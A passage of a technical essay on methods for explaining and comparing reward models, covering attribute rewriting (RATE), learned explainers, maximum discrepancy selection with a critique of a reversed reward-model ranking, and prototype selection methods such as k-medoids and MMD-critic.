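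That conclusion seems too strong. Sensitivity, the attribute closest to privacy, comes second on v1's list, and the two lists share three of their five attributes. The number of reversals also depends on the original margin. If v1 scored the chosen answer only slightly higher, almost any harmful rewrite would reverse the ranking, even if v1 responded to the same attributes as v2. Comparing the size of the score drops on a common scale would help separate these explanations.

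### Where the selection can mislead

The method finds pairs that are typical of both models, but the models may differ more on other pairs. In the study of the three models, the filter removed every pair on which the models' original preferences differed, so the selection could not include any disagreements. When three models choose between two answers, any split is two against one, so two of the three pairings of models disagree. If each pairing disagrees on 20% of the comparisons, the filter removes 30% of them. The removed comparisons may include the pairs that a developer most wants to understand, and finding those requires a rule such as selecting the pairs with the largest difference in margins.

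The filter is useful because GPT-4o cannot use the same set of rewrites to make the chosen answer worse for both models if they prefer different answers. With twice as many rewrites, a developer could avoid this problem by having both better and worse versions of each answer written, then using for each model the versions that go against its preference.

Another weakness is that the global ranking counts reversals, while the local ranking uses the size of the change in score. Suppose that half of a model's pairs have a margin of 1 and the other half a margin of 5. Reducing politeness always lowers the chosen answer's score by 2, which reverses half of the preferences. Reducing detail lowers it by 6 on 40% of pairs, which reverses all of those, and has no effect on the rest. Politeness has the higher flip rate, 50% against 40%, but detail has the larger average effect, 2.4 points against 2.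 A pair can therefore match the global ranking poorly even if the sizes of its score changes are typical of the model. Averaging each attribute's local rank over all pairs would give a global ranking that is also based on the size of the change.

A high τ can also arise by chance when there are many candidates. With 15 attributes, the τ between two unrelated rankings varies around 0 with a standard deviation of about 0.19, and the highest τ among 300 random rankings would be about 0.55 on average. A selected pair with a τ of 0.6 is therefore weak evidence that the model has a general pattern. The average τ over all pairs is more informative, because a value close to 0 means there is little general pattern for any single pair to represent.

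The models are also small by current standards. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026), for example, compares reward models with roughly 7 to 27 billion parameters. The check on two 8-billion-parameter models suggests some of the odd preferences persist at that size, but it isn't evidence that a newer model's ranking of attributes would resemble v1's or v2's.

### Rewriting twice

All of these results assume that a rewrite changes only what it was meant to change, but language models often tidy up other things as well. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) shows how much this can matter and proposes a correction.

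The goal is to measure an attribute's average effect on the score with everything else held fixed. The simplest approach, comparing the average scores of answers with and without the attribute, also picks up the effects of whatever tends to accompany it. For example, if negative film reviews contain more typos than positive ones, a reward model that penalizes typos will seem to penalize negativity. Rewriting each answer once to change the attribute removes much of this problem, but the rewrite may also correct the typos.

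RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimator) therefore rewrites each answer twice. The first rewrite reverses the attribute and the second restores it. For an answer that originally has the attribute, the two estimates are:

one rewrite: score of original − score of version without the attribute

two rewrites: score of restored version − score of version without the attribute

For an answer that originally lacks the attribute, RATE takes the score of the version with the attribute added and subtracts the score of the version with it removed again. In either case, RATE compares two texts that the language model has rewritten, so incidental changes such as typo corrections affect both.

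In one example from the study, the attribute was whether a review began with a vowel, which should not matter to a reward model. The original began with a vowel, was full of typos and scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant but also corrected the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. A second rewrite began with a vowel again, had no typos and also scored −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that the vowel lowers the score by 2 points, but comparing the two rewrites gives an effect of 0.

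The correction works exactly under two assumptions. The first is that the unintended changes do not depend on the direction of the rewrite. The second is that their effect on the score simply adds to the effect of everything else. Let f be the part of the score that comes from the attribute and the unchanged content, and g the part that comes from incidental features such as typos. Then:

score of restored version − score of version without the attribute = [f(with) − f(without)] + [g(second rewrite) − g(first rewrite)]

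The first bracket is the effect of interest. The second is zero on average, because under the first assumption the incidental features of both rewrites come from the same distribution. With a single rewrite, the second bracket would compare the original's features with those of a rewrite, so it might not average to zero.

Reber and colleagues tested this by adding more and more typos to reviews that began with a vowel. The estimates from raw averages and from single rewrites grew more negative, while the estimate from double rewrites stayed near zero. In a second test, they treated a sentiment classifier as a reward model and measured the effect of length, which should be close to zero. Double rewrites gave a stable estimate even when nearly all the long reviews were positive. The estimate from single rewrites also stayed fairly close to zero, but drifted down as the link between length and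 sentiment grew stronger.

The correction also changed the estimates for real reward models. Raw averages gave much larger effects for length, complexity and helpfulness than RATE did, and smaller effects for sentiment. NCSOFT had designed a reward model to reduce the length bias of FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1, and RATE showed a smaller improvement than the raw averages did. Reber and colleagues suggest that much of the apparent bias towards long answers may come from how people measure it.

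Some errors survive the second rewrite. One of the study's published samples is an answer listing what a degree in criminal justice prepares a graduate to do. GPT-4o made its sentiment negative by listing what the degree is *unable* to do instead. The score fell from 0.107 to 0.039, then rose to 0.109 when GPT-4o restored the positive sentiment. The negative version is probably also false, so the reward model may have been responding to the error rather than the sentiment. The falsehood doesn't cancel because one rewrite adds it and the other removes it, which violates the first assumption. Some attributes also don't suit some answers. When asked to make a neutral question about folding clothes more negative, GPT-4o eventually produced the phrase "annoyingly the same size".

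RATE can improve the global ranking more easily than the local one, because its errors cancel over many answers, but on a single pair the two rewrites may introduce different unintended changes. Reber and colleagues describe the approach of Jiang and colleagues as complementary to RATE, since it explains individual comparisons while RATE estimates average effects. One could reasonably combine them by ranking the attributes by RATE's estimates and then looking for pairs that match the ranking, rewriting each candidate several times to reduce the noise.

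The rewriting is unlikely to be too expensive. Reber and colleagues paid about $60 to rewrite 25,000 film reviews twice each. Rewriting both answers in 500 pairs twice for each of 15 attributes takes 30,000 rewrites. At the same price per rewrite, they would cost about $36, although long answers would cost more.

### Explanations without a fixed list

Double rewriting doesn't help if the important attribute is missing from the list. Jiang and colleagues chose their 15 attributes by hand, and RATE also needs someone to name an attribute in advance. If a reward model gives higher scores to answers that end with a stated confidence percentage, neither method will reveal this unless someone has thought to test for it.

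*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, September 2026) avoids the fixed list by training a language model, the explainer, to read a prompt and two answers and describe in its own words why a particular reward model scored one of them higher. Each description names a single behaviour that an editor could add or remove, such as answering the question before giving any context.

Training has two stages. In the first, the explainer learns to imitate descriptions written by GPT-4o for 4,825 pairs. In the second, it produces several candidate descriptions for each of 4,000 further pairs, and another language model tests each candidate by rewriting both answers. It adds the described behaviour to the lower-scoring answer, whose score should rise, and removes it from the higher-scoring answer, whose score should fall. Direct preference optimization then trains the explainer to favour descriptions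 that passed both tests over an equal number that failed. For explainers with 4 or 8 billion parameters, both stages together take about three and a half hours on one graphics processor.

One of the study's examples uses the prompt "Why can cattle fly?" The candidate behaviour was answering the question directly before adding context. Adding "No—cattle cannot fly" to the start of the weaker answer raised its score from 0.3 to 3.0. Moving the explanation to the start of the stronger answer lowered its score from 7.1 to 5.8. The description passes both tests, but the first did not isolate directness. The weaker answer had muddled the facts about whether cattle have wings, so the new sentence also made it clearer and more accurate. He and colleagues ask the rewriting model to preserve everything else, but they do not use RATE's correction.

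They then took 300 new pairs for each of three reward models and tested three explanations per pair. The table gives the share of explanations that passed in both directions when the explainer was built on Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model.

| Reward model | Fixed attributes | GPT-4o, own words | Trained 4B explainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1 | 21% | 36% | 48% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | 23% | 35% | 41% |
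| RM-Mistral-7B | 19% | 38% | 43% |

In three training runs for RM-Mistral-7B, the explainer led the fixed attributes by about 25 percentage points and GPT-4o by about 6. The 95% confidence intervals excluded zero every time, so these differences are unlikely to be due to chance.

The comparison may be unfair to the fixed-attribute method. To get three explanations per pair, He and colleagues had GPT-4o read the two answers and pick three attributes from the list. The original method rewrites the answers along all 15 attributes and uses the reward model's scores to identify which ones matter. The adapted version skips this step, so it tests GPT-4o's guesses about which attributes matter. The trained explainer had learned from thousands of results of the same kind of test on the same reward model.

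Many of the fixed attributes may also have counted as failures because they did not separate the two answers in the first place. They passed the adding test 25% to 30% of the time and the removing test 26% to 28% of the time, while rewrites that moved the scores at random would pass each test about half the time. Yet more than three quarters of the attributes that passed the adding test also passed the removing test. Attributes that did not separate the answers would explain this pattern, since the rewriting procedure requires a behaviour that is clearly present in one answer and absent or much weaker in the other. A description written for that pair will meet this condition more often than a general label such as "correctness".

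So the figures of 19% to 23% probably understate what the original method would achieve. The comparison with GPT-4o's own descriptions is more informative, because GPT-4o made the choice in both cases without using the reward model's scores. Letting GPT-4o write its own descriptions instead of choosing from the list raised the pass rate by 12 to 19 points, and the trained explainer added another 5 to 13. These gains are good evidence that specific descriptions fit these tests better than broad attributes, and some evidence that training on the scores helps. But more than half of the trained explainer's descriptions failed at least one test, and a description could pass with a tiny change in score in the right direction.

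The explainer can also supply a better list. He and colleagues collected its descriptions of 100 new pairs scored by RM-Mistral-7B, grouped similar ones and reduced them to 15 general patterns. These include patterns that would fit on a hand-made list, such as breaking a process into ordered steps, and some that are easier to overlook, such as stating a confidence percentage or closing with a short restatement of the main point. To compare two reward models, a developer could merge the patterns found for each, rewrite the answers along the merged list and select pairs by τ as before. The developer would need to use one list for both models, because rankings based on separate lists could not be compared.

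### Whether readers learn to predict the models

A representative pair should teach readers how a model behaves. The direct test is whether people who have seen the pair can predict the model's preferences on new pairs, a property researchers call simulatability. None of the three studies tested simulatability with people.

He and colleagues come closest. They gave a language model one explanation and the two answers it described, and asked which answer should score higher if the explanation were the only criterion. The language model's choice matched the reward model's 86% to 92% of the time with the trained 4B explainer's descriptions, and 72% to 74% of the time with the fixed attributes. But the explainer knew which answer had won when it wrote the description, so describing any clear difference between the answers would let a reader pick the winner, even if that difference had nothing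 to do with the score. The test also reused the pair the explanation described, so it does not measure what a reader would learn about other pairs.

A better design already exists for other kinds of explanation. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) has both people and language models predict a model's behaviour before and after seeing its explanations. Using only language models would be cheaper, but *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that they can bypass the explanations, so a correct prediction may not show that the explanation was useful.

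One group of readers could study ten representative pairs and another group ten random pairs, all with both reward models' scores. Everyone would then predict both models' preferences on the same new pairs. These should include many pairs on which the models disagree, because when the models agree, a reader can often predict their preferences by picking the better answer, without having learned how the models differ.

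## Selecting the pairs on which the two models differ most

A set of typical pairs can leave out the ones on which the two models disagree most. To find those, a developer can sort the pool by discrepancy and read the pairs at the top, a method called maximum discrepancy selection. The search needs no human labels, and a few labels are then enough to see which model is right on the selected pairs. This method produced the reversal described earlier, in which the leader on RewardBench 2 came last.

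### From grey squares to language models

The idea comes from research on perception. *Maximum differentiation (MAD) competition* (Wang and Simoncelli, 2008) compares computer models that predict what people see, such as how strongly a grey square seems to stand out from its background. A computer constructs images on which two models' predictions differ as much as possible. The usual test instead collects people's judgements of many images and counts how many each model predicts, but even thousands of images cover very little of the space of possible images.

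Their simplest example compares two models of contrast. In the first, contrast is the difference in brightness between a square and its background. In the second, it is that difference divided by the brightness of the background. Suppose brightness ranges from 10 to 100. The first model rates a square of 30 on a background of 10 and a square of 100 on a background of 80 equally, at 20, while the second rates them 2 and 0.25. If people clearly see more contrast in one than in the other, the first model is wrong. A test of the second model uses squares that it rates equally. It rates a square of 20 on a background of 10 and a square of 100 on a background of 50 both at 1, while the first model rates them 10 and 50.

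Wang and Simoncelli then compared two measures of image quality, mean squared error and structural similarity, using 200 pairs of constructed images and five viewers. At medium and high levels of distortion, mean squared error gave equal scores to images that viewers could easily rank by quality. Structural similarity did this less often. They stress that such a test can disprove a model but cannot prove one correct. They also warn that the constructed images may be highly unnatural, and recommend the method as a complement to ordinary testing.

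Selecting from a pool of real examples avoids the unnatural images. *I Am Going MAD* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2020) compared 11 image classifiers on 168,000 unlabelled photographs. For each pair of classifiers, it considered only the photographs on which both were at least 80% confident, and selected the 30 on which their predictions differed most in meaning. A disagreement between "chihuahua" and "watermelon", for example, counted for more than one between "chihuahua" and another dog. Five volunteers then labelled the 1,650 selected photographs. Exactly one classifier was right on 53.5% of them, both were right on 32.9% (a photograph can show two objects), and both were wrong on 13.6%.

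The resulting ranking had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the ranking by accuracy on the standard ImageNet test (1 means the same order and −1 the reverse). So a ranking based on extreme cases can still be close to the standard one. Wang and colleagues list as a limitation that the method only compares models with each other and does not measure their absolute performance.

In *Sample-Efficient Human Evaluation of Large Language Models via Maximum Discrepancy Competition*, Feng, Ding and colleagues (2024) extended the method to language models. They compared eight models in four areas, with 30,000 instructions in each. For each pair of models, they selected ten instructions per area, mainly by how much the two answers differed in meaning. Thirteen volunteers then judged the resulting 280 comparisons per area and could declare a tie.

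In mathematics, Feng and colleagues could check their ranking of seven models against the models' accuracy on a standard test. The order from the selected instructions was the same, except that the last two models were swapped. With the same number of random instructions, the second-best model came fifth. This is encouraging, but the comparison used only one random draw, which may have been unlucky.

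The selection also changed what the volunteers were judging. In the writing area, most of the selected instructions were open-ended requests, such as for a short story, where two answers have the most room to differ. The volunteers tended to prefer longer, more detailed answers to these. The comparison was therefore unlikely to reveal whether a language model was unusually good at short, tightly specified writing.

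### The rule for reward models

In January 2026, Luo and colleagues adapted the method to reward models as the Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competition, or PMDC. It starts with a pool of prompts and several answers to each. Both reward models score every answer, and min-max scaling puts each model's scores between 0 and 1. For every pair of answers to the same prompt, PMDC then computes:

discrepancy = | scaled margin A − scaled margin B |

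The method selects the k pairs on which the two reward models differ most. An adjudicator, here a language model, picks the better answer in each pair. A reward model wins when it prefers the answer the adjudicator picked and the other model does not.

With more than two reward models, PMDC repeats this for every pair of models. It then turns the wins into an overall ranking using the Bradley-Terry formula, applied to reward models instead of answers.

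The published pseudocode for PMDC puts the selection inside the loop over prompts, so implementing it as written would select k pairs for every prompt. However, the reported number of comparisons fits only a single selection over the whole pool.

The formula does not require the two models to prefer different answers. Scaled margins lie between −1 and 1, so the discrepancy lies between 0 and 2. If both models prefer the same answer, the discrepancy can still reach 1, when one model has a margin of 1 and the other a margin of 0. Only a discrepancy above 1 guarantees that the models prefer different answers.

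Two published examples show the arithmetic. The first prompt asks what will happen if one lemming jumps off a cliff. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B gave the two answers scaled scores of 0.907 and 0.319, while ArmoRM gave them 0.596 and 0.745:

| (0.907 − 0.319) − (0.596 − 0.745) | = | 0.588 + 0.149 | = 0.737

The second asks what light metals emit at different temperatures. ArmoRM's scores were 0.021 and 0.694, and those of Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-3B were 0.389 and 0.292:

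| (0.021 − 0.694) − (0.389 − 0.292) | = | −0.673 − 0.097 | = 0.770

The models disagree on both pairs by similar amounts, but about 80% of the first discrepancy comes from the Skywork model's margin, while 87% of the second comes from ArmoRM's. The Skywork model scores the two responses to the question about metals almost equally, so that pair is much more informative about ArmoRM than about the Skywork model.

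A developer who wants pairs on which both models have a clear preference could keep only the disagreements and sort them by the smaller of the two margins. The confidence filter that Wang and colleagues used has a similar effect.

### Ten reward models and a reversed ranking

Luo and colleagues applied PMDC to ten reward models. They drew 1,000 prompts and collected five answers to each, giving 10,000 pairs of answers. For each of the 45 pairings of models, they selected ten pairs of answers, 450 in all. Claude Sonnet 4 adjudicated. The table shows how often each reward model's preference matched the adjudicator's on the selected pairs, next to the model's score on RewardBench 2. The benchmark scores come from Malik and colleagues, except for ArmoRM's, which comes from Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*.

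| Reward model | PMDC rank | Agreement with adjudicator | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 1 | 91.6% | 75.8 |
| QRM-Gemma-2-27B | 2 | 74.8% | 76.7 |
| Reward-Model-Mistral-7B-instruct-unified | 3 | 65.3% | – |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 4 | 49.9% | 73.9 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B-v0.1 | 5 | 48.3% | 66.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 6 | 44.1% | 73.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 7 | 37.6% | 78.4 |
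| Reward-Model-Deberta-v3-large-v2 | 8 | 36.7% | – |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-3B | 9 | 26.0% | 74.7 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 10 | 24.9% | 84.1 |

Across the eight models with both figures, the rank correlation is −0.29, compared with 0.89 for image classifiers. All three models of the Skywork V2 series are in the bottom four, although they build on different language models, so the cause of the reversal seems to affect the series and not just one model.

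Luo and colleagues offer several kinds of evidence that the ranking is reliable. First, they varied k from 2 to 100 and found that the top 5 pairs per pairing already gave nearly the same ranking as the top 100. Some of this agreement is expected, because the top 100 include the top 5. The shared pairs make up only 5% of the top 100 at k = 5, but half at k = 50. Comparing the top 5 with the pairs in places 6 to 100 would remove the overlap.

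Repeating the whole procedure is a better test. In five runs with newly drawn prompts and language models, most reward models kept the same rank or moved by one place. The ranking was much less stable when each two reward models were compared on ten random pairs. That comparison is somewhat unfair to random selection, because two reward models agree on most random pairs, and pairs they agree on produce no wins. Drawing ten pairs at random from the disagreements would be a fairer baseline.

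The results could be stable across the five runs and still be biased, because all five used the same scaling, the same kind of adjudicator and the same extreme end of the pool.

Three researchers in natural language processing judged 200 of the selected pairs. Their majority verdict matched that of the adjudicator, Claude Sonnet 4, on 94.5% of the pairs. It matched Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdict on 92.5% and GLM-4-Plus's on 93.0%.

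Finally, Luo and colleagues fine-tuned a reward model on 4,500 selected pairs, with the adjudicator's verdicts as labels. They report that its RewardBench 2 score rose by 3.1 points, from 56.8 to 59.9. However, the RewardBench 2 score is a plain average of six category scores, and those in the same table average 56.8 before fine-tuning and 58.0 afterwards, a gain of 1.2 points. The model improved most on questions with several right answers (57.0 to 64.1) and on maths (51.6 to 56.1). It got worse at telling on-topic answers from off-topic ones (64.2 to 58.8) and slightly worse on safety (78.0 to 76.4).

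Even the smaller gain may not be due to the selection rule, since no model was fine-tuned on 4,500 random pairs for comparison. The starting model was also weak, scoring about ten points below the published version of ArmoRM it was based on.

### Why 24.9% is not an accuracy

The ten agreement rates average 49.9%, and they would average about 50% however good or bad the reward models were. When two models disagree on a pair, exactly one of them matches the adjudicator. Every model takes part in the same number of pairs, so the average has to be half, apart from the effect of any selected pairs on which both models prefer the same answer. The last row of the table therefore doesn't show that the model is wrong three times out of four in general.

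A model can have an agreement rate of 25% on the pairs where the two models disagree and still be highly accurate overall. Suppose model A is right on 97% of a pool and model B on 95%, and both are wrong on the same 2%. Then only A is wrong on 1% of the pool and only B is wrong on 3%, so they disagree on 4%. B is right on a quarter of those disagreements, which gives it an agreement rate of 25%.

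The number of comparisons behind the rates is also uncertain. With ten pairs per pairing, each reward model would have 90 selected pairs, and every rate would be a multiple of 1/90. The top model's 91.6% falls between two such multiples, 82/90 (91.1%) and 83/90 (92.2%). All ten rates are consistent with 900 pairs per model, so the table may be based on the top 100 pairs per pairing. That would also explain where the 4,500 pairs for fine-tuning came from.

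A developer with only two reward models has much less evidence. Ten selected pairs give ten verdicts, and if the two models were equally good, the verdicts would still split 8–2 or more unevenly about 11% of the time. A 7–3 result is very weak evidence of which model is better, even on the pairs where they differ most.

### Five published pairs

Luo and colleagues print five selected pairs in full. Each involves a Skywork V2 model, and in each the adjudicator agreed with the other reward model. The table gives the margins computed from the printed scores. A positive margin means the first answer scored higher.

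| Prompt | Skywork V2 model's margin | Other model's margin | Discrepancy | Adjudicator's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One lemming jumping off a cliff | +0.588 | −0.149 | 0.737 | Second |
| A poem for Women's Day | −0.428 | +0.192 | 0.620 | First |
| How to stop an aggressive cat | +0.533 | −0.066 | 0.599 | Second |
| AI in healthcare | +0.540 | −0.290 | 0.830 | Second |
| Light from hot metals | +0.097 | −0.673 | 0.770 | Second |

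The cat example shows why it helps to compute the margins before reading any commentary. QRM-Gemma-2-27B's printed scores are 0.817 for the first answer and 0.883 for the second, so it slightly preferred the second, as the adjudicator did. These scores contradict the accompanying text, which states that both reward models favoured the first answer and would therefore mean that they agreed on this pair.

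The commentary then describes the Skywork model as biased against comprehensive analysis, although the model preferred the answer labelled "Comprehensive Analysis". The labels showing which reward model preferred which answer are also reversed in the healthcare example.

The explanations need similar caution. Luo and colleagues see a preference for short answers in the lemming, healthcare and metals examples. As printed, the two healthcare answers are about the same length. In the other two examples, the answer that the Skywork model scored lower opens by calling the question "fantastic" or "excellent". A reward model that penalizes flattery would produce the same preferences as one that penalizes length. Two examples can't show which explanation is right, but scoring the answers again without their opening sentences could.

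The adjudicator's instructions listed seven criteria, from accuracy to practicality, and required it to return only its choice. The lists of each answer's strengths and weaknesses, published as reasons for the verdicts, are therefore someone else's interpretation.

### Why might the benchmark's leader come last?

Luo and colleagues suggest that fixed benchmarks overestimate how well Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B performs on unfamiliar cases. This is possible, because the prompts they used were rewritten to be harder and more varied, and a model can do well on a benchmark and badly elsewhere.

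The model's other results make this explanation less convincing. Liu and colleagues, who developed the V2 series, found that it beat every other open reward model they tested on all seven benchmarks they used. On one of these, which consists of people's choices between chatbot answers on a public website, the V2 models ranked ninth and seventh by PMDC scored 69.1 and 70.6, compared with 60.6 for ArmoRM and 63.6 for a revised version of PMDC's winner. A broad failure to generalise would probably have lowered the V2 models' scores on this benchmark too.

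A second explanation is that the two models' margins are on different scales. Suppose two reward models are both 75% accurate and make independent errors, but one has margins scaled to be twice as large as the other's. If true quality differences and errors follow bell curves of equal width, the model with larger margins will be right in nearly nine in ten of the disagreements among the top ten pairs in a pool of 10,000. This is because the selected pairs are mostly ones on which that model has an unusually strong preference, and its strong preferences are more often right than the other model's weak ones.

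Under min-max scaling, a few outlying scores can create such a gap by accident. If that had happened to the V2 models, they would have lost unfairly. The printed examples give little support for this, since the V2 model had the larger margin in four of the five and still lost. But five examples chosen for illustration are weak evidence about the other pairs.

A third possible explanation, the adjudicator's taste, is unlikely to account for the result. The three researchers disagreed with the adjudicator, Claude Sonnet 4, on 5.5% of the pairs they judged. If errors occurred at that rate and were spread evenly over the models, correcting them could raise the last model's rate from 24.9% to about 30% at most. Each reward model takes part in a fifth of the selected pairs, so nearly all of the errors would have to go against that one model for correcting them to bring its rate up to 50%.

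A taste shared by the adjudicator and the three researchers is harder to rule out. In the cat example, both answers choose the same correct option and differ mainly in presentation, and the commentary credits the winner with clearer formatting. On a benchmark that tests whether a reward model can judge content despite differences in style, the two V2 models above score 81.1 and 82.6, compared with 67.6 for the revised version of PMDC's winner. The V2 models may have lost some comparisons because they gave less weight to presentation than the judges did. Whether that is a fault depends on what the developer wants.

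The rule may also be picking out a small number of extreme errors. Let q be how much better the first answer really is, and write each model's margin as q plus an error. Then:

margin A − margin B = (q + error A) − (q + error B) = error A − error B

The real difference in quality cancels, so the rule selects the pairs on which the two models' errors differ most. A reward model that is usually better can still lose on most of these pairs if its rare errors are large. Suppose B is very wrong on 100 pairs in a pool of 10,000 and right on 90% of the rest, while A is right on 80% of the pool. B is right on 89.1% of all pairs, but the top ten could all come from the 100 pairs on which it fails. If A is right on those ten, B loses 10–0. This would be consistent with the V2 models losing most of the printed examples by large margins.

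These explanations can be tested, because they predict different results.

| Explanation | Check | Expected result if it is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Poor generalisation | Label a random sample of all disagreements in the same pool | The V2 model loses most of these too |
| Scaling | Repeat the selection with standard deviations or Bradley-Terry probabilities | The V2 model moves up the ranking |
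| Shared taste of the judges | Ask ordinary users to judge the same pairs, or use only questions with checkable answers | The V2 model's agreement rate rises |
| A few extreme errors | Compare the top pairs with disagreements of medium and small discrepancy | The V2 model loses at the top but not further down |

The second check takes the least work, since it needs no new scores and only the pairs that were not selected before need labels. The pool already contains maths and programming questions for the third check, but the rewritten questions would need new reference answers. More than one of the explanations may be true.

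### When to use the rule

Maximum discrepancy selection is most useful for finding faults when labels are scarce. If a reward model badly misjudges 1% of the pool, ten random pairs have about a 10% chance of including one of its mistakes, and even 100 random pairs will include none more than a third of the time. If the mistakes have large margins and the other model does not share them, the ten pairs on which the models differ most may all be such mistakes. A developer can then read them, form a hypothesis about the cause and test it on new pairs.

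The pairs on which the two models differ most are by definition unusual, so they are a poor guide to how the models usually differ or to which model agrees more with people.

*Measuring Discrimination to Boost Comparative Testing for Multiple Deep Learning Models* (Meng, Li and colleagues, 2021) gives a small example of the difference between ranking models and measuring their accuracy. Three models have accuracies of 67%, 50% and 33% on six test items. Two well-chosen items are enough to rank them correctly, but the accuracies on those two items are 100%, 50% and 0%. The item that all three models get wrong is useless for ranking, though it would be the best choice for someone looking for faults.

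Meng and colleagues also suggest a way to reduce the influence of outliers. They draw items at random from the quarter that best separates the models, instead of taking only the top items. Their scoring method needs many models, but the random draw would work with two. A developer could pick ten disagreements at random from the quarter with the largest discrepancies. The selection would then depend less on a few strange scores, but it would sometimes miss the worst fault.

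With either version, the selected pairs can all show the same thing. When Feng and colleagues selected ten writing instructions purely by how much the answers differed, four were about poetry.

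## Covering the different kinds of disagreement with a small set

Suppose two reward models disagree on 1,000 pairs in a pool. The disagreement is about length in 600 pairs, whether to refuse a request in 300, and code in 100. If the pairs about refusals have the largest margins, the ten most extreme disagreements may all be about refusals. A proportional set of ten would have six pairs about length, three about refusals and one about code.

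Ten random disagreements would usually come closer to those proportions, but they would match them exactly only about 11% of the time and would include no code about 35% of the time. A developer who knew the kinds in advance could draw a fixed number from each, but usually nobody knows them, since finding them is the reason for looking. Instead, a program can group similar disagreements and take a prototype (a typical real example) from each group. All such methods need a measure of how similar two pairs are.

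### What makes two disagreements similar

An embedding model turns a text into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. A developer can represent a preference pair as one vector by joining the prompt's vector, the first answer's vector minus the second's, and the two reward models' margins on a common scale.

The order of the answers within each pair can make the same disagreement look like two opposite ones. Suppose model A prefers the short answer and model B the long one on two pairs, but the short answer comes first in one pair and second in the other. The two differences then point in opposite directions. Putting A's preferred answer first in every pair solves this.

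The weight of each part decides which pairs count as similar, as three invented disagreements show:

| Pair | Prompt | A prefers | B prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | What causes hay fever? | Short answer | Long answer |
| 2 | Do hay fever tablets make you drowsy? | Refusal to give medical advice | Direct answer |
| 3 | Why does bread rise? | Short answer | Long answer |

If the prompt gets the most weight, pair 1 belongs with pair 2, and the groups show which topics the models disagree on. Pair 1 belongs with pair 3 if the difference between the answers gets the most weight, and the groups then show which kinds of difference the models judge differently. The margins should probably get little weight, because a heavy weight on them would group strong disagreements together whatever their content. A sensible start is to weight the prompt and the answer difference equally, then check how much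 the groups change as the weights change.

*What's In My Human Feedback?* (2025) describes a way to find differences that people can name. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that rewrites a long vector as a combination of a few features, such as the use of emoji, from a large learned list. The method then tests which features predict the answer that people chose. A developer could replace the human choice with a reward model's preference, or group the disagreements by these features directly. The paper reports that adding the prompt to the vectors did not consistently improve predictions of human preferences. That is some reason to start from the answers, though a developer who wants to know *where* two models differ still needs the prompt.

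General-purpose embeddings have another weakness. Poché, Hervier and Bakkay (2023), in *Natural Example-Based Explainability*, note that distances between inputs reflect the data more than the model, and describe methods that measure distance in a model's internal layers instead. They also warn that people may not see why a program rates two examples as similar. For example, a person shown two red, round objects may think the colour matters when the model responds to the shape. Nameable features reduce this problem, but vectors from a reward model's internal layers could make it worse.

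### k-medoids and greedy coverage

The k-medoids method chooses k real pairs, the medoids, to minimize the total distance from each disagreement to its nearest medoid. A common version starts with k random pairs as medoids, assigns every disagreement to the nearest one, then replaces each medoid with the member of its group that has the smallest total distance to the other members. It repeats these two steps until nothing changes. Different random starts can give different results, so it helps to run the method several times and keep the result with the smallest total distance.

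K-medoids minimises the total distance between pairs and their nearest medoids, so it can neglect small groups. Suppose ten unusual pairs each lie 5 units from the nearest medoid. Giving them their own medoid would reduce the total by at most 50 units. Adding a second medoid among the 600 pairs about length would reduce it by 120 units if it brought each of those pairs 0.2 units closer on average. K-medoids would then select two examples about length and none from the unusual group.

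Greedy coverage instead starts from a radius, and each pair covers all the disagreements within that distance of it. The method picks the pair that covers the most disagreements, sets those aside, and repeats. If the radius were just large enough for one pair to cover each kind of disagreement in the opening example, the first pick would cover 600 disagreements, the second would bring the total to 900, and the third would bring it to all 1,000. The resulting set is not always the best possible, but it covers at least 63% (1 − 1/e) as many disagreements as the best set of the same size.

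The radius is hard to choose. If it is too small, each pair covers only itself, and if it is too large, one pair covers everything. ProtoSelect, which Poché and colleagues describe, also uses a fixed radius. It was designed for labelled classes and balances the number of prototypes against the number of points left uncovered and the number covered by a prototype of the wrong class. Treating agreements and disagreements as the two classes would make it useful here. A prototype would then be penalised for covering many agreements, which would favour areas where the models disagree consistently over those where they disagree occasionally.

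### Matching the whole distribution with MMD-critic

Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016), in *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize!*, proposed a method called MMD-critic, which selects prototypes and then looks for examples that the prototypes represent badly. It measures similarity with a kernel, a function that takes two vectors and returns a number. The usual choice is the Gaussian kernel:

k(x, y) = exp(−γ × squared distance between x and y)

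It gives 1 for identical vectors and nearly 0 for distant ones, and γ controls how quickly it falls. Let x₁ to xₙ be all the disagreements and z₁ to zₘ the selected ones. The squared maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD², measures how badly the selection matches the whole:

MMD² = (1/n²) Σ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) − (2/nm) Σ k(xᵢ, zⱼ) + (1/m²) Σ k(zᵢ, zⱼ)

(This "discrepancy" is between two collections of pairs and has nothing to do with the difference between two models' margins.) The three terms are average similarities: among all the disagreements, between the disagreements and the selection, and within the selection. The first doesn't depend on what we select, so minimising MMD² is the same as maximising

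J = 2 × (average similarity of the selection to all disagreements) − (average similarity within the selection)

The first part of J favours typical pairs, and the second penalises pairs that resemble each other. MMD-critic starts with an empty selection and keeps adding the pair that gives the highest J.

Here is an invented case with five disagreements, three about length (L1 to L3) and two about refusals (R1 and R2). The table gives their similarities.

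| | L1 | L2 | L3 | R1 | R2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.58 |
| L2 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.54 |
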